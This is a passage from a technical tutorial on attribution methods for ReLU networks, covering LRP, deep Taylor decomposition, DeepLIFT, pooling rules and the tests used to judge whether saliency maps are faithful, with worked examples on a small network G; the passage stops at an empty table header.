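The same step works for any number of layers. The assumption holds for the output unit, whose relevance is F and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. If it holds for one layer, the calculation above shows that it holds for the layer below, and so on down to the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved the equality in *Not Just A Black Box* by showing that the intermediate denominators cancel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved it by induction in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

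Both proofs require zⱼ to include the bias. The bias then absorbs relevance equal to bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ, the amount Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition assigns to it. Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator so that all the relevance goes to the inputs. On G this gives (2, −1), which sums to the output but no longer equals gradient times input.

Ancona and colleagues also found that, for any activation f, LRP-0 is the gradient-times-input calculation with f(z)/z in place of the slope f′(z) at every unit. The two methods agree everywhere only if f is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero, as it is for ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value. Shrikumar and colleagues state that the methods agree for all piecewise-linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 1 is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its ratio f(z)/z is 1/2 and its slope is 0.

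For the curved activation tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so LRP-0 differs from gradient times input but stays bounded. Sigmoid and softplus are not zero at z = 0, so their ratios grow without bound as z approaches 0. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid's ratio is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule gave no meaningful scores on networks with either activation and concentrated the scores on a few features.

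By the same formula, ε in a ReLU network replaces the slope of 1 at each active unit with z/(z + ε), which is close to 1 for a strongly active unit and close to 0 for a weakly active one. A large ε therefore filters out weakly active units. A tiny ε has almost no effect on the exact scores, and computing gradient times input gives the LRP-0 scores of a ReLU network without the unstable divisions.

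### Where the z-plus rule comes from

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived the z-plus rule by applying a Taylor expansion to one unit at a time. They treat a unit's relevance as its output hⱼ times a constant, Rⱼ/hⱼ, and look for a root, meaning a set of input values r at which the unit's output just reaches zero. Each input's relevance is its weight times its distance from the root:

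wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − rᵢ) · Rⱼ/hⱼ

Assume that all the inputs are at least zero, as they are after a ReLU layer, and that the bias is not positive. Starting from the actual inputs, shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction t and leave the others alone. At t = 1 no positive term would remain in zⱼ, so zⱼ must reach zero somewhere on the way. Shrinking by t removes t·zⱼ⁺, so the root is at t = zⱼ/zⱼ⁺. An input with a positive weight has then moved by xᵢ·zⱼ/zⱼ⁺, and since hⱼ = zⱼ for an active unit, its relevance is

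(xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Inputs with negative weights have not moved, so they get nothing. This is the z-plus rule.

The relevances depend on the choice of root. The output unit of G has inputs (2, 1) at the point (3, 1). The z-plus root is (1, 1), which gives the inputs relevances of (1, 0). Shrinking both inputs proportionally leads to the root (0, 0) and relevances of (2, −1). The nearest root is (1.5, 1.5), which gives relevances of (0.5, 0.5). Montavon and colleagues use this choice to derive another rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to squared weights. All three expansions are exact because the unit is linear between each root and the actual inputs.

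Montavon and colleagues require scores to be nonnegative and add up to the output. They note that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. G does contain such evidence, since x2 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the z-plus rule gives x2 a score of 0. Real inputs contain such evidence too. When Ancona and colleagues blanked out the lowest-ranked pixels of a handwritten digit, the output rose.

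In a deep network the derivation is only approximate, because the factor Rⱼ/hⱼ depends on the same inputs and the expansion treats it as fixed. Positive biases violate the assumptions, so Montavon and colleagues treat them as extra inputs that absorb relevance. Pixel values can also be negative after the usual rescaling. For pixels between a lowest value lᵢ ≤ 0 and a highest value uᵢ ≥ 0, the same argument leads to a rule that shares relevance in proportion to

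xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

This quantity is never negative. They use it for the first layer and z-plus for the rest.

### DeepLIFT

LRP divides the output itself. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in their 2016 paper, divides the change in output from a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records the change Δ in every value. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that caused it, so it plays the part of a slope over a finite distance:

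- For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight.
- For a ReLU or another unit with a single input, it is Δh/Δz. This is the Rescale rule.
- Across layers, multipliers combine as slopes do in the chain rule: multiply them along each route from a feature to the output, then add up the routes.

The score of a feature is its change times its multiplier.

With a zero baseline, the value entering the first hidden unit of G goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The second hidden unit and the output unit both have multipliers of 1. The scores are

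x1: 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2

x2: 1 · 1 · (−1) = −1

They sum to 1, the change in output. They also match the LRP scores computed without the bias in the denominators, because every unit of G outputs zero at this baseline.

Integrated Gradients gave (1.5, −0.5). Ancona and colleagues explain that the results differ because DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network. Along the line to (3, 1), the output unit is off for the first half, while the second hidden unit is already rising. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the line, so it treats the hidden unit's entire rise as lowering the output. The two methods still agreed closely in most of Ancona and colleagues' tests on images and text, and DeepLIFT needs no integral.

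DeepLIFT also avoids the jumps that gradient times input makes at region borders. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this for a single ReLU with a bias of −10, where DeepLIFT's score for x rises gradually from zero as x passes 10.

The Rescale rule can still give no credit to a feature that matters. For min(x1, x2), written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), it attributes the entire change in output to the smaller input. The 2017 paper therefore adds the RevealCancel rule, which splits the change entering a unit into a positive part and a negative part. The rule averages each part's effect before and after the other is added, which gives a two-player Shapley value at every unit. On G, it gives (1.5, −0.5) at (3, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) at (4, 1), matching the true Shapley values at both points. In larger networks, it only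 approximates the Shapley values.

### Max pooling and MaxOut

A unit that takes a maximum outputs only the largest of several values, so each method needs a rule for handling the others. The gradient passes only through the largest value. LRP-0 can do the same by dividing a MaxOut unit's relevance among the terms of the piece with the largest value, and the proof above then still holds.

For MaxOut, the 2016 DeepLIFT paper has a rule that follows the straight path from the unit's baseline inputs to its actual inputs. It cuts the path into segments, on each of which a single piece wins, and averages the winners' weights:

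mᵢ = sum over segments s of l(s) · wᵢ(s)

Here l(s) is the fraction of the path in segment s, and wᵢ(s) is the winning piece's weight for input i. For a single unit, this is Integrated Gradients.

The MaxOut form of G is max(0, x1 − 1, x2) − max(0, x2). Along the path (3t, t), the largest piece in the first unit is x2 until t = 1/2 and x1 − 1 after that. Each feature therefore has a multiplier of 1/2 in the first unit, so x1 contributes 1.5 and x2 contributes 0.5. In the second unit, x2 is the largest piece along the whole path and contributes 1, which the output layer subtracts. The scores are (1.5, −0.5), while the ReLU form of G gave (2, −1), so DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network is written.

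For max pooling, the same paper uses a simpler rule that attributes the whole change in the maximum to whichever value is largest at the actual input. This can fail when a different value was largest at the baseline. Suppose two pooled values go from (1, 2) at the baseline to (1, 0) at the actual input. The maximum falls from 2 to 1 because the second value fell, but the first value is now the largest and has not changed, so the rule would have to divide by zero. The segment rule correctly attributes 0 to the first value and −1 to the second, and it can be used for max pooling because max pooling is a special case of MaxOut.

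A third option is to share relevance among all the candidates. Montavon and colleagues divide a pooling unit's relevance in proportion to the pooled values. Bach and colleagues give a range of pooling rules, with shares proportional to xᵢᵖ. For pooled values of 3 and 1, p = 1 gives shares of 75 and 25 per cent, p = 2 gives 90 and 10, and the larger value's share approaches 100 per cent as p grows.

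The table below shows the three options applied to the three-piece unit in the MaxOut form of G. At (3, 1), the unit's pieces equal 0, 2 and 1. The first two rows use LRP-0 within each piece.

| Rule for the three-piece unit | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shares in proportion to the pieces | 2 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Segments from a zero baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 | none | 1 |

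Winner-takes-all matches the network's local behaviour, but its scores jump when the winner changes. Segments suit a comparison with a baseline. Sharing credit among the candidates removes the jump when they are nearly equal, but it also credits losing candidates, which don't affect how the output responds to small input changes. Sharing also requires nonnegative candidates, which are normal for pooling after a ReLU layer but not for MaxOut pieces.

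### What positive-only rules lose

The z-plus rule produces clean pictures that outline objects, while LRP-0 tends to produce noisy ones. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) argues that the clean pictures contain almost no information about the later layers, which decide between the classes.

They treat the backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer. Column j of a layer's matrix lists the fractions of unit j's relevance that go to each unit below. Under the z-plus rule no fraction is negative, so each step takes a weighted average of the columns below it, which makes the columns more alike. Suppose every layer has two units and the columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Relevance that starts entirely on the first unit becomes (0.504, 0.496) after three layers, and relevance that starts entirely on the second becomes (0.496, 0.504). After ten layers the difference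 is about one part in ten million, so the result barely depends on where the relevance started.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The scores then point in the same direction whatever relevance the later layers pass down. Only their overall size can change, and rescaling the picture for display removes that too. Negative fractions can prevent this convergence. For example, if each layer's matrix has columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the product of three layers has columns (14, −13) and (−13, 14), so the difference between the columns grows. This growth may be one reason signed scores look noisy.

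The theorem does not establish how far the scores converge in real networks, which have a limited number of layers. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 images for each of three networks: a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, five times per image, and compared the directions of the resulting scores at earlier layers. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule they tested. For z-plus, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge.

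They also compared pictures for the correct class with pictures for a randomly chosen class. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, z-plus gave nearly the same picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones also barely changed the converging methods' pictures. Guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed this test too. Sarpong and Commey use it as their example of how modified backward rules fail such checks.

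The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, even though its matrices contain negative numbers, so some negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its rule for weighted sums lets positive and negative contributions feed into each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different explanation. A ReLU is active when its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input. In a wide layer with random weights, the components of the active weight vectors perpendicular to the input cancel, and what remains points along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that for one such layer, rules that filter out negative terms return approximately the input. They take the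 scores to show the input information that the network uses, and they expect the scores to change little when the weights are randomised. The theorem explains why the pictures look sensible, but it supports the criticism more than it answers it, because a recognisable cat is poor evidence of what a trained network has learned if an untrained network produces one too.

The loss may not matter for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local details predict the disease and the image contains no competing objects.

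### Using different rules in different layers

Many practitioners respond to the criticism by using signed rules near the output and positive-leaning rules in lower layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the final fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. The relevance entering the convolutional layers then still depends on the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended this kind of combination in 2019 and reported that the resulting heatmaps distinguished classes better.

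Sixt and colleagues tested the combination and found that it solves part of the problem. On VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, randomizing the later weights did change the pictures. It mostly changed the brightness of whole areas and left the fine detail within each area the same, because convergence started again as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. Such a picture can indicate roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but its fine outlines give little information about the class.

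The combination did not help on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass sends the same signal to every position at that point. Whether mixed rules avoid the loss therefore depends on the architecture. The gamma rule is a milder compromise, since for any finite γ it keeps some negative fractions and the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

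### Backward rules as games

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and the alpha-beta rule as outcomes of two-player games. A token starts at the output unit and moves backward along the network's connections. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue. The turn passes to the opponent when the token crosses a connection with a negative weight, and stays with the same player when the weight is positive. Players who play optimally continue through units that are on and stop at units that are off.

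In the first version, the Stopping Game, chance picks the next connection in proportion to its absolute weight, and each route is weighted in proportion to the total absolute weight at the units it leaves. The gradient with respect to a feature is the weighted number of arrivals on the first player's turn minus the weighted number on the opponent's turn. In G at (3, 1), the output unit has weights 1 and −1, so the total absolute weight is 2 and each connection has probability 1/2. The token reaches x1 on the first player's turn and x2 on the opponent's turn, each with a weighted count of 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the gradient is (1, −1).

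In the second version, the Routing Game, the players choose the connections, and a bonus for randomness stops them from always taking the best one. A temperature τ controls the bonus, and the probability of moving to an input is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. The paper proves that on ReLU networks τ = 1 gives exactly the alpha-beta rule, for every α and β. Deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the z-plus special case. Lower temperatures concentrate relevance on the largest contributions, as a higher power p does for pooling.

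The games also let us compare two backward passes by the routes they take instead of the pictures they produce. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, starting from the output, the distribution of routes moved far from the original after the first layer. The pictures often kept their structure. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the alpha-beta picture still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original after all the weights had become random, the highest of any method tested. *Playing the Network Backward* concludes that the information disappears when the routes are added up into a picture, and accepts that the pictures still fail. The routes don't help someone who looks only at the picture. Networks with different weights can also be expected to use different routes, so the route measure does not yet show that an explanation is good.

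The more practical result is a set of new adjustments, such as lowering the temperature or steering away from units that are sensitive to noise. The researchers tuned every method on 50 images and tested it on 565 others. For the transformer, they held the attention pattern fixed when applying the rules. Localisation is the share of relevance that falls on the labelled object. Pixel flipping is a deletion score, so lower is better. Noise sensitivity is the largest change in the scores under small changes to the input.

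| Method on ViT-B/16 | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game also had the best localisation on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) and, narrowly, on ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711). On a second set of photographs, it kept its lead on the transformer without further tuning. But it was worse than the established LRP rules at finding the pixels that the output depends on, even when tuned for that purpose. A network may use the background to recognise an object, and scores concentrated on the object would then leave out part of what the network used.

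## Testing an attribution

As the Routing Game's mixed results showed, which attribution looks best depends on the test. Arithmetic checks come first because they have exact answers.

### Arithmetic checks

The first check is whether the scores reproduce the local linear model. The gradient multiplied by the input, plus the constant, should equal the network's output. The constant has to be calculated from the biases, because calculating it as f(x) − Ax would make the check succeed automatically.

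The second check is whether the attributions add up to the right total. For Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value, they must add up to the change in output from the baseline. For gradient times input and LRP-0, they must add up to the output once we include the biases' contributions. A wrong sum reveals an error, such as explaining a probability instead of a logit, but a correct sum is weak evidence that the attribution is right, since both (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) have the right total for G.

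The third check changes one feature by a small amount δ. If the activation pattern stays the same, the output must change by exactly δ times the slope. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 lowers G from 1 to 0.5, as its slope of −1 predicts. Raising x2 to 2.5 gives 0 instead of −0.5, because the input leaves the region at x2 = 2. We can apply this check to gradient times input after dividing each score by the feature's value. We cannot apply it to Integrated Gradients, because dividing its scores gives average slopes along the line from the baseline.

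The regions of an image network can be very small, so the steps must be tiny. Rounding can then hide the change in the output, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that very small steps sometimes left the computed output unchanged. Higher-precision arithmetic helps reduce this rounding problem.

### Deletion and insertion

Larger changes require other tests. In a deletion test, we replace features with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring, and record the output after each step. In an insertion test, we start from an empty input and restore the features in the same order. The area under the output curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

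With zero as the neutral value, deleting x1 first from G at (3, 1) gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0. Deleting x2 first gives 1, 2 and 0, so ranking x1 first scores better on the test. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the z-plus rule all rank x1 first. They get identical results, even though their scores for x2 range from −1 to 0, because the test uses only the order of the features.

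Other tests also use the sizes of the scores. They remove many sets of features and correlate each set's total score with the change in output. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten metrics in one notation, four of this kind and six based on rankings. They note that metrics often conflict, and prove that scores with the best possible correlation for every collection of sets would be optimal on all ten.

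Such scores do not exist even for G at (3, 1). Removing x1, removing x2 and removing both each change the output by 1 in absolute terms. If we compare removing nothing, x1 alone and both, a perfect correlation requires x2 to score 0. If we compare removing nothing, x2 alone and both, it requires x1 to score 0 and x2 to score above 0, so no pair of scores can satisfy both requirements.

The replacement value also matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on 116 breast MRI samples. Their classifier was a transformer, so it was not piecewise linear, but the test works the same way. They replaced patches with a value darker than any in the scans, a brighter one, or the image's own minimum. They also tried attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculation.

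The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the methods. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activations with the gradient for a class to make a coarse map, and HiResCAM is a variant of it. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights.

| Ranking | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
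| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking did about as well as the best method, probably because the patches themselves disrupted the prediction. Attention masking separated the methods from chance much more clearly. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the order of the two best methods depends on the replacement, but the two differ by at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. A convolutional ReLU network has no attention to mask, so anyone testing one should try several replacements and include a random ranking each time.

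Poolpol and colleagues also warn that some methods explain a particular class, while others produce one map for the whole prediction. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain last-layer attention, which is not class-specific, scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining a specific class. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and it is unclear whether the ranking of methods would hold for a stronger one.

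### Retraining after removal

A network's output may fall after pixels are deleted because the altered image is unfamiliar, so the fall does not prove that those pixels were informative. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held much of the information.

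The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then trains new networks on the result. A better ranking should cause a larger loss of accuracy. The first trial used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

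On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two other methods did much better. Both compute gradients on noisy copies of the image, then either average the squared gradients or take their variance.

ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that produced the attribution. If two features carry the same information, a new network can learn from whichever remains, even if the original relied entirely on the other. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal this redundancy.

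A map with no information about the network can also get a good ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two random binary features and a label that always equals the first. Suppose an attribution correctly identifies which feature each model uses. If we replace it with a ranking that puts the first feature on top for every model, the ROAR score improves, because removing that feature always destroys the information about the label.

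The problem also occurs with real images. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions.

This is probably because blurred maps remove connected areas, which neighbouring pixels can't replace. On photographs of birds, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels missing were 71 per cent accurate, compared with 28 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle. ROAR is therefore better evidence about where images hold information than about what a particular network uses.

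### Randomizing the network

An attribution that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

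The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible.

Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the object's outline stays visible. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that judging the maps by eye can be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT was also sensitive to the weights.

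The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues argue against ranking methods by how much their attributions change when the weights are randomized. Pure noise scores very well on this measure, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity.

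A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If a pixel does not affect the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the network's output, whatever weights the upper layers have, so its score should stay at zero. Skip connections preserve more structure because they carry signals around the randomized layer. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated.

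In Binder and colleagues' occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the randomization results. Binder helped develop LRP, but the arguments about noise and ignored pixels don't depend on which method one prefers. The choice of task also affects the results. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

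When randomizing a few layers changes an attribution only slightly, the result is hard to interpret. The evidence against the method is much stronger if randomizing every layer leaves the attribution unchanged, because the network then computes an entirely different function.

### Tests with known answers

We can measure errors directly if we build a problem whose correct attribution we already know. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this with a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map had 458 values, which were deviations from the normal temperature with realistic correlations between places. The output was a sum of one function per place:

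F(x) = C₁(x₁) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ was piecewise linear with five kinks and equalled 0 at xᵢ = 0. With a zero baseline, the true contribution of each place was therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained a ReLU network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output, compared with 65 per cent for linear regression. For every test map, they calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the true contributions. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

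| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| LRP-0 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 |
| Gradient | almost 0 |
| SmoothGrad | almost 0 |

Gradient times input and LRP-0 are the same calculation on a ReLU network, so the first four rows contain three separate results. The gradient's figures would be low even if its slopes were perfect. If a place contributes 2x, the slope is always 2, but the contribution changes sign with x. Temperature deviations are positive about as often as negative, so the slopes would have little correlation with the contributions.

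The z-plus rule gave every location a score with the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. Mamalakis and colleagues found that its scores matched the absolute sizes of the contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, so the rule was mixing evidence for and against the prediction.

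The benchmark is favourable to these methods because its features do not interact. Occlusion would recover every contribution exactly if applied to the true function F, so its correlation of only 0.8 reflects differences between F and the network. These differences are likely due in part to the correlation between neighbouring temperatures, since a network can assign part of one temperature's contribution to another with little loss of accuracy. An accurate network has therefore not necessarily learned the intended contributions.

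Correlated features also make rankings change when we retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If two features are interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced such reversals to below 1 per cent, but the average ranks interchangeable features as tied and no longer describes any one model. Rankings that differ between retrained networks may still each be correct for their own network.

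*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) tests attributions for image networks on 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. It measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell of the class being explained. Evenly spread scores would give 0.25, and a perfect result would be 1.

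The test has three versions, each with 2,000 attributions per method. In GridPG, the network sees the whole grid, so it may legitimately use a dog in one cell as evidence for another breed elsewhere. In DiFull, each cell passes through the network separately and has its own classifier. Other cells cannot influence that classifier's output, so any score they receive is certainly wrong. DiPart separates only the classifiers, so information can still leak across the borders between cells.

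In DiFull, gradient-based methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Grad-CAM failed when the same class appeared in two cells, since it highlighted both. In GridPG, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored poorly when computed at the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at the last convolutional layer, where people normally apply Grad-CAM. Comparing methods at different layers had exaggerated their differences. The trends were similar across seven architectures.

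Noise caused much of the difficulty with pixel-level attributions. Averaging Integrated Gradients over a window 257 pixels wide made it localise better than Grad-CAM on VGG19. Similar smoothing of gradient times input helped on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalization.

LRP with the z-plus rule in its convolutional layers did best at the input pixels. The gamma rule localised poorly with values of γ up to 0.01 and well with larger ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that positive-leaning rules succeed here because they preserve the signs from the last layer, though they ignore negative contributions in the intermediate layers. They also added two units with cancelling effects to a DiFull network, which left its function unchanged. The z-plus rule then gave almost all the relevance to the disconnected cells. DiFull can detect errors like this but cannot check the scores within the correct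 cell.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

An attribution method can recover contributions well and still give no reliable information about local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a precise version of this for complete and linear methods.

Imagine someone who sees only a feature's score and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. For example, the output may rise or fall while the feature stays within δ of its current value. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly choosing the second. Both refer to the worst case over all possible models. For any decision rule, the theorem gives

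specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip that ignores the score already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions besides completeness and linearity:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of ±δ. If the baseline is a set of data, some of it must lie outside.
- The possible models include functions with either behaviour inside that range and any continuous two-piece linear continuation outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise-linear behaviours.

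A single feature at x = 3, with baseline 0 and δ = 1, shows why the theorem holds. The function ReLU(x − 2) rises between 2 and 4, while ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) falls there. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 3, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. By changing a function outside this range, we can set its baseline output, and therefore the score, to any value. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs, because a feature that acts alone must get the same score as in a one-feature model.

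The theorem covers *recourse*, such as whether an applicant should raise or lower a value to get a loan. It also covers *spurious features*, such as whether a watermark affects a diagnosis from an X-ray. A score of zero for the watermark does not show that the model ignores it. The theorem does not apply to small classes of models, such as linear ones, or to the gradient when the changes stay within the region.

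Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The gradient's result on images is unsurprising, because a 10 per cent change in a pixel can cross many linear regions.

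Asking the model directly avoids the problem. To find out whether a feature matters, we can vary it at random n times and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε within a range δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

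1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of about 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, a probability above 90 per cent is estimated to require about 20,000 evaluations.

For a piecewise-linear network, we can compute the effect of varying one feature exactly. ExactLine can find every kink in the output as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. For G with x1 = 3, the output is 2 − x2 for x2 between 0 and 2, and 0 above that. This answers both the recourse question and the spurious-feature question without sampling.

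### Matching the test to the meaning

Few of these tests examine the network's internal computation. Randomization tests show only whether the scores depend on the weights. Zhang and McMillan's test is more direct because it switches off the channels that carried the original prediction.

| Test | Sense of faithful | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Small step within a region | Local behaviour | The slopes are correct there |
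| Sum of the scores | Response to changes | The total change from the baseline is correct, but not necessarily its division |
| Deletion and insertion | Response to changes | The ranking predicts the effect of that particular replacement |
| Retraining after removal | None directly | The removed features held information about the label |
| Parameter randomization | Internal computation, weakly | The scores depend on the learned weights |
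| Switching off the original channels | Internal computation | The selected features act through the same channels |
| Synthetic data with known contributions | Response to changes | The scores match the contributions, if the network learned the intended function |
| Disconnected grid cells | Response to changes | Cells without influence get no credit |
| Direct queries or ExactLine | Local behaviour and response to changes | The output responds as observed over the range tested |

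## Converting a network without changing its function

The cancelling units that Rao and colleagues added to their networks changed the z-plus scores but not the outputs. Ordinary engineering can also change a network's attributions without changing its outputs, for example when developers merge layers to make a trained network faster or replace a unit that their software does not support.

An exact conversion leaves an attribution unchanged if the attribution depends only on the function and the baseline. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline meets this condition because it uses only the function's outputs. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients meet it wherever the slopes exist, since a function has the same slopes however a network computes it. LRP and DeepLIFT use the values of hidden units, so their scores may change, depending on the rule and the conversion.

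Three networks, A, B and C, compute max(x1, x2) exactly and provide a simple test. A is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), B is x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), and C is the average of the two. The linear terms reach the output through skip connections. The table gives the scores at (3, 1), where the output is 3, with a zero baseline for the methods that need one.

| Method | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Rewrite C |
|---|---|---|---|
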